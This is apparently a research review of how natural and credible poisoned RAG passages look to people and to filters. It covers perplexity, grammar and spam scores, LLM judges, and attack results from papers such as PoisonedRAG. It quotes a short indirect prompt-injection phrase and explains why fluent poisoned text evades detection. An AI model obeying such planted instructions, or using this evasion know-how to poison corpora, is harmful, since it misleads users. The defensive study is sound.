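# Measuring how natural and credible poisoned passages look to human readers

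## Poisoned passages and the people who read them

A poisoned passage is a text that someone has planted or altered in a document collection, or corpus, so that a search or question-answering system will retrieve it and pass its content on to users. Most work on the subject measures how often a system retrieves poisoned passages and how often its answer changes as a result. A smaller body of work measures how the passages look to people. This is hard to measure because "looks natural" can mean several things and different readers may see a passage under very different conditions.

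### From a planted text to a wrong answer

A language model on its own can draw only on its training data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives it documents when someone asks a question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) divide this process into two steps in *PoisonedRAG*. In the first step, a retriever converts the question and every text in the corpus into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar content. The retriever selects the few texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. In the second step, the language model uses those texts to answer the question.

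*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that retrieve only two, three or five texts per question. The corpus such systems search can be enormous. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) follows common practice in using the English Wikipedia of December 2018, cut into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. The model therefore works from a fragment, whereas a person who clicks through to the source sees a whole page, often with headings, surrounding text and an author's name.

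Changing an answer therefore doesn't require access to the model. According to Zou and colleagues, a planted text must rank among the texts retrieved for the target question and then lead the model to the wrong answer. In their running example, the question is who heads OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. They added five passages per question to a corpus of about 2.7 million texts and got the answer they wanted on 97% of the questions in one test set (the attack success rate). Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried the same method on questions from the same dataset and measured 62%. The rate fell to 11% after they added more texts containing the correct answer, so the danger depends a good deal on what else is in the corpus.

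An attacker can plant a text simply by posting it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists Wikipedia, social media and public forums as places where attackers do so, and Zou and colleagues add that an attacker could run their own website or be an insider who can write to a company's private documents. As a harmless demonstration, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. "Every word is a lie," he later wrote in an article quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). Germain recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the page's claims within 24 hours.

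### Four kinds of text

Germain's page was ordinary prose, but many texts in the research literature are nothing like it. A rating of "poisoned passages" therefore means little unless we know which kind the raters saw.

**Word strings optimised for a retriever.** Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, introduced corpus poisoning as an attack on retrievers that work with vectors. Their software replaced the words of an ordinary passage with ones that raised the retriever's score on a group of questions, whether or not the result made sense. A passage aimed at basketball questions contains the run "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades". A few words fit the topic (the Bulls are a team, Russell was a player), but the rest is noise. Zhong and colleagues called the sequences highly unnatural, showed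 that a small language model could separate them from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly, and noted that real platforms also have spam filters and moderators.

Later papers still use these passages as a baseline. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) includes them among its test attacks, as does Qian's *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which also uses them in its human rating study. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the original experiments and found the results largely reproducible, though the attack was weaker against more advanced retrievers and they noted its lack of realism. These passages are a weak baseline for naturalness, because almost any grammatical sentence looks natural beside "mega litter bulls elk". A comparison with benign passages, meaning ordinary texts from the same corpus, is more informative.

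**Real documents with a few words replaced.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, took web documents that averaged 1,129 words and replaced about 4% of the words with synonyms to push the documents up a search ranking. Most of the original text survives, but the replaced words can read oddly. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied word swaps meant to fool programs that classify film reviews, and found "Great character interaction" changed to "Gargantuan character interaction". Such swaps are not meant to add falsehoods, but a bad one can still change the meaning, as when a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike" in another review.

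Zou and colleagues had a language model write short paragraphs supporting wrong answers. In one, the Dutch wear purple instead of orange for King's Day, a custom that "marks their national holiday with a vibrant purple sea of natives". The grammar is fine, but the phrasing is odd. Others support the false answer with an invented setting. "In Kidstown, children can buy cars for leisure and education" is fluent, but no adult would accept it as an answer to a question about the minimum age for buying a car. Pereira and colleagues used passages with a neutral, encyclopedic tone, the kind of poisoned text closest to ordinary reference writing.

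**Passages that carry instructions to the model.** Zou and colleagues give an example that begins "When you are asked to provide the answer for the following question" and then dictates the answer. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early paper on this technique, which it calls indirect prompt injection. *RefineRAG* (2026) distinguishes it from knowledge poisoning, which feeds the model misinformation rather than trying to take control of it. The clue for a human reader also differs, since there may be no fact to check and no grammatical error, only a sentence in a reference text that addresses a machine.

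Real test passages often mix these kinds. One version of Zou and colleagues' method puts the target question, word for word, before a readable paragraph. The other opens with garbled text such as "chanting when? someone doing se se come out sounded" and continues with the same paragraph about the release of a phone. *Needle-in-RAG* treats the two versions as separate attacks, which seems right, since a rater would easily tell them apart. Qian's own passages are also hybrids. Each is a real passage with some words changed, followed by a sentence from a language model that states the false claim.

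A passage doesn't have to look natural to work on the machine. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, texts carrying instructions had a 94% attack success rate, compared with 62% for the model-written paragraphs on the same question set. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) notes that highly effective poisoned documents may be easy to identify by their odd phrasing, repetition or blunt claims. That can protect people only if someone reads the documents.

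### Who might be looking

A moderator can see the passage before it enters the corpus, or shortly afterwards. On Wikipedia this is a volunteer who reviews new pages and recent edits. The volunteer knows the site's conventions and can check the rest of the page, the edit history and the account behind the change. Moderators judge whether a contribution belongs there, so a true paragraph can fail if it is unsourced or badly placed. Qian tried to approximate this reader by giving 150 passages, formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs, to three volunteers with editing experience, who judged whether each would survive an initial review. They had no account history, edit history or surrounding page, and Qian lists these gaps as limitations. Some sources have no moderator, as with Germain's hot-dog page, which nobody had to approve.

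The corpus administrator runs the collection that the system searches. The administrator can compare a suspect passage with millions of benign ones and delete it, but can't read everything. At ten seconds a passage and eight hours a day, reading the 21 million Wikipedia passages would take about 7,300 days. In practice, the administrator depends on automatic filters and reads, at most, the passages they flag. The anomalies to look for at that scale are text unlike the rest of the corpus and clusters of near-copies around one question.

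A user who opens a cited source already knows the question and has read the answer, and probably wants to confirm it or learn more. The user may not think of tampering, but can see the page itself, including any signs of who wrote it and why. Someone who followed the citation to Germain's article would have found a grammatical text on a real technology journalist's website, describing a championship that is rather hard to believe. Users who never click see only the system's answer, so the style of the poisoned passage makes no direct difference to them.

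Almost all the human data come from a fourth reader, the annotator, who stands in for the other three, often for pay. Annotators know what the researchers tell them. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults, 200 recruited through the paid platform Prolific and the rest through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks. They first told participants that computer-altered text is text in which a program has replaced some words with others. Participants then read five altered and five original reviews in mixed order and judged whether each was written by a human or altered by a computer. Qian's main study used ten annotators with research experience in language processing, and three quarters of their 600 documents were poisoned.

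Neither set-up resembles ordinary reading. The participants knew that some texts had been altered, were asked a question that invited suspicion, and read sets in which at least half the texts were altered. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, inserted at most 500 passages into a corpus of millions, less than 0.02% of the total. An annotator may well catch things that a user would miss. But an annotator who sees an isolated paragraph has no page history to consult and usually no reason to look up the facts, and so may also miss things that a user would catch.

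### Four questions inside "stealth"

Papers on poisoning tend to use one word, stealth, for several different qualities. Qian formally defines stealthiness as perplexity below a set limit, where perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. But the human study in the same paper collects separate ratings for fluency, coherence, apparent factual plausibility and suspiciousness, which suggests that perplexity alone was not enough. Wu and colleagues asked their annotators about grammar, whether someone had attacked the document, and whether it kept its original meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues define naturalness as how far people perceive a text as written by a human, and they measure it mainly by how often people suspect that a computer wrote it.

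It helps to keep four questions apart:

- Is the passage fluent, that is, grammatical and easy to read?
- Does it fit its source: the site, the author and the format it claims to come from? This is source plausibility.
- Do readers find it credible, so that they trust the claim or whoever is making it?
- Do readers notice tampering?

Morris and colleagues illustrate the difference between fluency and fit with the line "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" It is readable and keeps the sense of Shakespeare's original, but Shakespeare never used the word "gonna". They also note that suspicion depends on context, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework can look wrong in an academic paper.

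An invented passage shows how far the answers can come apart. Suppose a regional encyclopedia has this entry:

> The lighthouse at Carrow Point was completed in 1871. A spiral staircase of 212 steps leads to the lantern room, which is open to visitors from May to September.

Suppose also that the staircase has 148 steps and that someone changed the number last week. The passage is fluent and fits an encyclopedia very well, though it would be out of place in a tide table. Most readers would believe it, because the number doesn't matter to them and they have no reason to doubt it. Someone who climbs the stairs every morning would not believe it. An annotator who sees only these two sentences has no basis for suspecting tampering, but a moderator with the edit history open can see that a new account replaced 148 with 212.

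Fluency and truth are independent here, and the same problem affects the filters that people use to choose training data for language models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran one such filter on text from Poison Fountain, which supplies deliberately corrupted writing. The filter rated 42.6% of that text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The test concerned training data rather than a retrieval corpus, but a filter that scores surface quality does not check whether text is true in either setting.

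Suppose a visitor to Carrow Point posts a review on a travel site: "Lighthouse is having 148 step, I count two time with my daughter." The sentence is true but clumsy. It would look absurd in the encyclopedia but normal among other travellers' reviews, where the detail about counting twice might even make it more convincing than the polished entry. A fluency score ranks the false encyclopedia entry above the review. An annotator who has just read that a program altered some of these texts could easily flag the visitor's sentence and miss the encyclopedia's.

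## Scores computed from the text: perplexity, grammar and spam measures

Papers on poisoning usually report at least one automatic measure of how a passage reads, most often perplexity, and a corpus administrator can filter passages by the same score. Other programs count grammar errors, check whether sentences are well formed, look for repeated keywords or compare an altered text with its original, but the different measures often give conflicting results.

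### How perplexity works

A language model works through a text from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the words that actually followed. Qian uses the standard formula:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)] )

Here n is the number of words, and P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. In practice the units are tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. The formula multiplies the probabilities, divides 1 by the product and takes the nth root.

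Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, and 1 divided by that is 400. The sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.5, which is the same as if each word were one of 4.5 equally likely options. If a strange word with a probability of 0.001 replaced the third word and the other probabilities stayed the same, perplexity would rise to about 14.

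One strange word has that much influence only because the sentence is so short. In a passage of 100 words, making one word a hundred times less likely raises perplexity by about 5%. This may partly explain why Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, found perplexity detection insufficient against documents with a handful of added tokens. A model with no information about the lighthouse at Carrow Point would assign similar probabilities to 148 steps and 212 steps, so the false number would barely change the score.

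### Setting a cut-off

A perplexity of 40 is hard to interpret without knowing how ordinary text scores. Qian used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to score benign passages from Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia. The mean was 28.4 and the standard deviation was 12.7. 95% of the benign passages scored below 48.6, and Qian set the cut-off at 50.

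A cut-off chosen this way flags nearly 5% of benign passages by design. In a corpus of 21 million passages, that would be about a million false alarms. If the corpus also held 500 poisoned passages and the filter caught 94% of them, the administrator would have to read roughly 2,000 flagged passages to find each poisoned one.

Qian tried this filter and three others on four kinds of poisoned text: Zhong and colleagues' word strings, Zou and colleagues' passages, texts from GASLITE, an attack that limits how unnatural the wording may become, and Qian's own fluent hybrids. The figures are the share of each kind that the filter caught.

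| Filter | Word strings | Zou and colleagues' passages | GASLITE texts | Fluent hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Trained detector | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Distance from benign vectors | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

The perplexity filter is very good at catching word noise, as expected given the word strings' average perplexity of 847. Qian attributes the 94.2% figure to a different attack in the text, but the results table lists it under these strings. Zou and colleagues' passages averaged 413, which is far too high for readable paragraphs, so Qian presumably tested the version that opens with garbled text.

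The 8.7% measures how often two implementations of the same score disagree, and isn't evidence that the passages read naturally. Qian's procedure kept a passage only if it scored under 50, so a filter set at 50 should have caught none of them. It caught a few because a separate program did the filtering, and that program could split the text into tokens differently or cut the passage at a different point.

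Qian also scored passages with Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, and 91.3% of the accepted passages passed its threshold too. But the two models ranked a sample of 500 documents in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84), so the second check adds only a little independent evidence.

The last two filters in the table are a simplified detector that Qian trained on the word strings and a filter that measures how far a passage's vector lies from those of ordinary passages. Neither uses perplexity, and each caught about a third of the fluent hybrids. These rates are hard to interpret because Qian doesn't report how many benign passages the two filters flagged.

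### Perplexity as a stand-in for readers

Qian's human ratings offer some support for using perplexity in place of readers. The benign passages, the fluent hybrids, Zou and colleagues' passages and the word strings ranked in the same order by annotators' average fluency rating as by average perplexity. This is an easy test, though, because the last two groups had very high perplexity. A harder test is whether perplexity can separate poisoned from clean text when both are readable.

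Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. Their poisoned passages aim to make a RAG system give a vague, noncommittal answer. A language model wrote the passages, so they are fluent from the start. The researchers scored them with Llama-2-7B and compared them with benign passages that the system had retrieved. They used three datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and FiQA (questions about personal finance and investing), with 477 to 495 benign and 236 to 275 poisoned passages from each.

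| Collection | Clean passages, mean | Poisoned passages, mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means that perplexity separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, poisoned passages tend to have lower perplexity than clean ones, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would tend to remove clean passages before poisoned ones.

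In the first row, the poisoned passages averaged less than half the perplexity of the clean ones, yet in a random pair the poisoned passage was slightly more likely to have the higher score. The clean passages' scores had a standard deviation of 101, and since perplexity can't fall below 1, a few very high scores must have raised their mean. The typical clean passage probably scored around 12, much like the poisoned ones.

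HotpotQA has the opposite pattern. The means are almost equal, but the poisoned passage had the higher perplexity in about three pairs out of four. Zhang and colleagues note that even there, a cut-off that caught the poisoned passages would also flag many legitimate ones. Reporting only mean perplexities can therefore mislead readers in either direction.

On FiQA, the clean passage had higher perplexity than the poisoned one in about 80% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe the poisoned documents as more fluent, but "more predictable" would be safer, because no human reader compared them with the clean ones. People who discuss their finances online write less predictably than a language model does. Llama-2-7B, which computed the perplexity scores, was also one of the three models used to generate the poisoned documents, and a model would be expected to give low perplexity to text like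 its own.

Flagging low scores instead of high ones would help on FiQA, but Zhang and colleagues reject the idea because it would penalise well-written legitimate passages, and on HotpotQA it would tend to flag clean passages rather than poisoned ones. The poisoned scores cluster tightly, with a standard deviation of about 2 on both Natural Questions and FiQA. A single cut-off can't exploit that, but a filter for a narrow band of scores might if few clean passages fell inside the band. The Natural Questions result suggests that many would.

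Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that, in their view, succeed when a person reads the top search result and finds nonsense. They report much lower perplexity for their passages than for earlier ones made by word substitution, although both kinds are nonsense to a reader.

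### The scoring model and the collection

Different models give the same text different scores. Qian's benign passages from Natural Questions averaged 28.4 with GPT-2 and 22.7 with Llama-2-7B, and the word strings averaged 847 and 612. A newer model usually predicts text better, and it may also divide the text into different tokens, which changes what the formula averages over. A cut-off of 50 chosen for GPT-2 therefore has to be set again for another model.

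The choice of benign text matters just as much. Qian applied the cut-off from Natural Questions to MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, where benign passages averaged 30.2 with GPT-2. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-2 on MS MARCO, but the original passages in its test averaged 45.1. The two papers sampled different passages, which alone may explain the gap.

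Bigdeli and colleagues' data also show how much sampling can affect scores. They picked some passages from places 51 to 100 in the search results for a query and others from much further down. Before any alteration, the first group averaged 37.3 and the second 51.4. The average passage in the second group would count as suspicious under Qian's cut-off. A comparison between poisoned and benign text needs benign passages from the same source, of similar length and on similar subjects, with both sets scored by the same program.

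### Grammar checkers and acceptability classifiers

Bigdeli and colleagues studied attacks that alter existing passages to raise their search ranking. They scored the altered passages in several ways, including with LanguageTool, a grammar checker that lists suspected errors in a text and suggests corrections. They also used an acceptability classifier, a language model that scores a text between 0 and 1, where higher means better formed. The classifier was trained on CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a set of single sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English.

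The table compares the original passages with five altered versions. PRADA, the method of Wu and colleagues, changes individual words. Brittle-BERT adds a short string of words, EMPRA adds longer fragments, and AttChain rewrites larger stretches. CRAFT, the method Bigdeli and colleagues propose, adds a sentence. The error counts come from a smaller sample than the other two columns.

| Text | Grammar errors | Perplexity | Acceptability |
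|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 8.5 | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 5.6 | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| EMPRA | 4.0 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 2.1 | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | 2.2 | 42.5 | 0.8 |

PRADA and Brittle-BERT score badly on all three measures, though which is worse depends on the measure. Results for the others are much less consistent. AttChain's texts have slightly fewer grammar errors than the originals but a clearly lower acceptability score. EMPRA's have nearly twice as many errors as the originals but lower perplexity, so a report could make them look natural by giving only perplexity, or unnatural by giving only the other two measures.

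The original passages also contain about two suspected errors each. A grammar checker may flag a product name, an abbreviation or a missing comma, all of which are common on web pages. As with perplexity, the count is meaningful only when compared with the count for similar benign text. It does not measure whether readers notice the same errors.

An acceptability score can go up when a passage gets worse. Bigdeli and colleagues show a passage about tax forms for employees of religious congregations, which scored 0.87 in its original form. One attack added "Income tax returns are required for receipt of your income tax return." The sentence is grammatical and makes no sense, and the score rose to 0.89. (EMPRA's version of the same passage ends with the fragment "Learn how to do U.S." and scored 0.70, so the classifier does react to broken sentences.)

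CoLA also consists of single sentences, so a classifier trained on it does not learn to judge whether one sentence belongs after another. Bigdeli and colleagues list a failed attack that added a sentence about the length of a day on Venus to a passage about waiting times for disability hearings. Both parts are good English, so a sentence-by-sentence check would find nothing wrong, but a reader would notice the mismatch at once.

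### GRUEN

GRUEN gives a whole passage a single score between 0 and 1, meant to cover grammar, fluency and coherence. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *AIP*, applied it to poisoned documents that promote particular products or medicines. Their documents averaged 0.883, compared with 0.711 for Zou and colleagues' passages and 0.446 for Zhong and colleagues' word strings.

Passages carrying instructions to the model also scored 0.446. It's strange that they got the same score as word noise, because they are mostly ordinary English commands. Either the table has a mistake or GRUEN handles one of the two kinds badly. The comparison also includes no benign documents, so there is no way to tell whether 0.883 is normal for these collections.

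This test is circular in the same way as Qian's perplexity test. Chaturvedi and colleagues planted a phrase in their documents only if the GRUEN score was high enough, so a good final score is partly a result of that selection. They acknowledge that they ran no human evaluation.

One of their documents shows why that would have been useful. It recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for parasitic infections, uses the word "cost-effective" three times and twice ends a sentence with "efficient medication procurement at a budget-friendly price!" It also praises the drug as an option that "aligns with the goal of identifying and suggesting medicines/treatments". The grammar is fine, but the document reads like an advertisement written from a list of keywords, and few people would mistake it for medical reference writing.

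### Repetition and spam

Repetition is a particular weakness of perplexity, because repeating a phrase makes a text more tedious but lowers its perplexity, which counts as a better score. Once a phrase has appeared in a text, a language model gives the same phrase a much higher probability when it starts again. If the four-word sentence with a perplexity of 4.5 is repeated, and the model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the eight words together is about 2.2. A third copy of the sentence lowers it to about 1.8.

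EMPRA's version of the tax passage has a milder form of this. The original begins "You may need to fill out Form 2106", and the added text begins "you may need to fill out Form 1040". A reader would probably notice the repetition. A language model can easily predict most of those words the second time, which may help explain why EMPRA's texts had a lower average perplexity than the originals.

Spamicity detectors test for this kind of problem directly. Search engineers developed them to catch web pages stuffed with keywords. The detector scores a document on whether certain terms occur unnaturally often, and flags it if the score passes a threshold the operator chooses. In Bigdeli and colleagues' test on passages from MS MARCO, the detector flagged EMPRA's and AttChain's texts more often than the originals, and CRAFT's texts about as often as the originals. It therefore caught a difference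 in EMPRA's texts that perplexity had missed, although it would presumably also flag some honest pages that repeat their subject a lot, such as product listings.

Chaturvedi and colleagues ran three filters on their promotional documents. A spamicity detector and a perplexity filter each caught 26.67%, and a "fluency" filter caught 33.33%. The fluency filter uses the average log probability of the tokens, and perplexity is calculated by negating and exponentiating that same average. With the same model and equivalent cut-offs, these two filters would therefore flag exactly the same documents.

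They used GPT-2 for the fluency filter. For perplexity they name only a tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens but can't assign probabilities to them, so it is unclear which model produced those scores. The percentages may also rest on very few documents. The experiments placed five poisoned documents in each of three collections, and 26.67% and 33.33% match four and five documents out of fifteen, which would mean the filters differ by only one document.

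### Similarity to the original

When a poisoned passage is an altered version of a real one, researchers often report how similar the two are in meaning. They usually compare the vectors of the two texts, which typically gives a number near 1 if the content is much the same and a lower number if the texts are unrelated.

Bigdeli and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9 for PRADA and for Brittle-BERT on MS MARCO. These two methods had the worst perplexity and acceptability scores, so a text can stay close to its original in content and still read badly. AttChain, which had the fewest grammar errors of the five, scored lowest on similarity, at 0.7 to 0.8, because it rewrites more of the passage. A high similarity score suggests that the subject hasn't changed much, but it is little guide to how the altered text reads. A vector that captures the general topic may also barely change when a number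 or name is altered.

The measure also requires an original passage. Zou and colleagues' paragraphs, such as the one about purple clothes on King's Day, have no original because a language model wrote them from scratch.

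## Language models as judges of naturalness

A judge model is a language model that rates or ranks texts in place of a human reader. It can process a whole passage, so it may detect an out-of-place sentence, such as one about Venus in a passage about disability hearings. It is also much cheaper than a panel of readers. But its score depends heavily on how the researcher words the request, and papers on poisoning use at least four different kinds of request.

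### Ratings and yes/no questions

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to ask it for a numerical score. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the fluency of altered web documents from 1 to 5, using a sample of 32 documents per attack method. Their own method averaged 3.77, and an earlier one called MCARA averaged 3.81. The two are effectively level, since the gap amounts to a total of about one rating point across 32 documents. It's harder to say whether 3.8 is a good score, because Wei and colleagues discuss only how the attacks compare with each other, not with ordinary web pages.

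Chaturvedi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, in three yes/no questions, whether each text was meaningless, unintelligible, or gibberish. They turned the answers into a naturalness score from 0 to 3, where higher is better. They describe adding a point for each "yes", but that would give gibberish the top score, so they presumably counted the "no" answers.

Zhong and colleagues' word strings scored 0, as did passages containing instructions to the model. Texts from an attack called TrojanRAG, Zou and colleagues' passages, and Chaturvedi and colleagues' own promotional documents all scored 3. No kind of text scored 1 or 2. The three questions mean nearly the same thing, so a judge that answers "yes" to one will usually answer "yes" to the others, and asking all three adds little to asking one.

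That question only separates gibberish from prose. The doxycycline advertisement, the false encyclopedia entry about Carrow Point and the visitor's clumsy but true review are all prose, so all three would probably get full marks. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge the limits of relying on a model's judgement alone and also report GRUEN, which does give the three top-scoring attacks different scores.

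Passages carrying instructions scored 0, tying with the word strings as they did in the GRUEN results. This second tie makes it more likely that the same texts or figures ended up in both rows of the table.

### Rankings and pass/fail filters

A ranking avoids ties, because the judge has to put one text above another. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, gave GPT-5 mini one poisoned document from each of seven attack methods, in shuffled order and without labels. They told it to act as a security expert and rank the documents from most to least likely to be poisoned. The prompt listed six signs to look for:

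- garbled text or syntax errors
- material that looks awkwardly inserted
- contradictions or disjointed reasoning
- unusual or repetitive formatting
- unexpected commands
- stiff, robotic or overly formal language

A method's "stealthiness rank" is its average position, from 1 (always the most suspicious) to 7 (always the least).

Chen and colleagues also tested a pass/fail filter, in which GPT-4o mini read one document at a time and judged whether it contained content designed to manipulate a RAG system. The table gives the ranks on the BioASQ (biomedical literature), FinQA (financial reports) and TiEBe (news events) collections, and the share of poisoned BioASQ documents that the filter flagged. The GCG and DIGA attacks mostly produce garbled text, while language models wrote the PARADOX and MIRAGE documents.

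| Attack method | Rank, BioASQ | Rank, FinQA | Rank, TiEBe | Flagged, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 100% |
| DIGA | 2.08 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 100% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2.31 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 86.4% |
| Instructions to the model | 4.67 | 4.80 | 4.97 | 27.6% |
| Zou and colleagues | 5.79 | 5.10 | 5.31 | 1.1% |
| PARADOX | 5.67 | 5.58 | 5.67 | 0.6% |
| MIRAGE | 5.64 | 5.76 | 5.54 | 2.6% |

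The ranks mostly show the same divide as the 0 to 3 score, with garbled text at one end and prose at the other. The last three methods are close together, and each ranks first in one collection.

The ranks 1 to 7 add up to 28, so a method can only move up if another moves down. If three fluent methods replaced the three garbled ones, MIRAGE's rank would probably fall towards 4 even if its documents stayed the same. The total is also useful for checking the figures. In a second experiment, where the poisoned document contradicted a whole source instead of a single fact, the TiEBe ranks add up to only 27.7, so either a figure is wrong or some rankings were incomplete.

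The prompt said only that some documents might be poisoned, but all seven in each ranking were, so the ranks again lack a benign comparison. Chen and colleagues still describe their documents as indistinguishable from benign content to both human and algorithmic auditors. They collected human labels only on whether the system's answer had changed, not on how the documents read.

The filter test included benign documents, and the filter flagged none of them. The percentages fit a test with 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 benign documents per method. The filter rarely flagged anything that wasn't garbled, and its accuracy on the MIRAGE documents was 51.3%. Chen and colleagues liken this to random guessing, but random guessing would also have flagged about half of the benign documents. The filter caught only about a quarter of the passages carrying instructions, although embedded instructions were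 the first sign listed in its prompt.

A yes/no answer also doesn't show how close the judge came to flagging a document. With a numerical score, an administrator could lower the cut-off and see how many benign documents were then flagged. Zero false alarms in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In the Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 63,000 false alarms.

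### What the checklist leaves out

All six signs in the ranking prompt concern form and coherence, not whether the claim is true or the source exists. A judge following the list would therefore wrongly rank the visitor's true but clumsy review as more suspicious than the false Carrow Point entry, as a fluency score would. Some honest documents would also seem suspicious, since biomedical abstracts are often stiff and formal, and financial reports repeat the same layout page after page.

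The filter's prompt comes a little closer to testing whether a document is true, because it mentions content that seems deliberately misleading. But the judge had only the document and what it had learned in training, which is little help with an obscure subject.

Both prompts also supply a suspicion that ordinary readers lack, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' instructions did for their participants.

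In the body of their paper, Chen and colleagues say that the judge ranks documents by fluency and coherence, but they prompt it to assess how likely the documents are to be poisoned. A sentence that gives orders to a language model can be fluent and still look poisoned. A high stealthiness rank therefore can't be read as a measure of fluency, or of the chance that a person would notice something wrong.

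### How closely judges match people

In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) had GPT-4o and three people rate the readability of the same texts from 0 to 5. Both put the texts in the same order, but GPT-4o gave lower scores, averaging 2.10 at one level where the human ratings averaged 3.92.

Such a gap hardly affects a comparison of which of two attacks reads better, but it greatly affects any claim that depends on a cut-off. To measure the consequences, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups, built from several families of models, with 4,501 existing human ratings. The ratings came from workers who had judged AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits.

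All 33 judges ordered the answers better than chance, though by a modest margin. Twenty-nine gave lower scores than the workers on average, and the median gap was 1.18 points. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. One judge's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its scores bunched around the cut-off and it accepted 78.4%. Usefulness at work is a different quality from naturalness, but on any rating with a pass mark, a judge can come close to the human average and still accept a different share of answers.

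The evidence on fluency is mixed. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score news summaries on four criteria. They compared the scores with the median rating of three experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, both worse than chance.

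People can do just as badly, since crowd workers' fluency ratings of the same summaries had an alpha of −0.39 against the experts. The rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement, because it called for text without formatting problems and all the summaries are in lower case. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently harsher than the experts, even if it ranks the summaries in the same order, so part of the disagreement may again be due to scale.

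Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the activity inside the judge models. On fluency, these classifiers reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60. They had an advantage over the judges because they had learned from expert ratings. But when the researchers also fitted the judges' output to expert ratings, it improved but still fell short of the best classifiers. The judge models apparently held information about fluency that their scores didn't reflect.

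Other comparisons found much closer agreement between model judges and human raters. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a model judge and human raters scored 100 machine-written answers with the same rubric. Their average fluency scores were 4.34 and 4.39, and the correlation was 0.86. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also reports sufficient agreement on fluency, but weaker agreement on whether a text followed its instructions.

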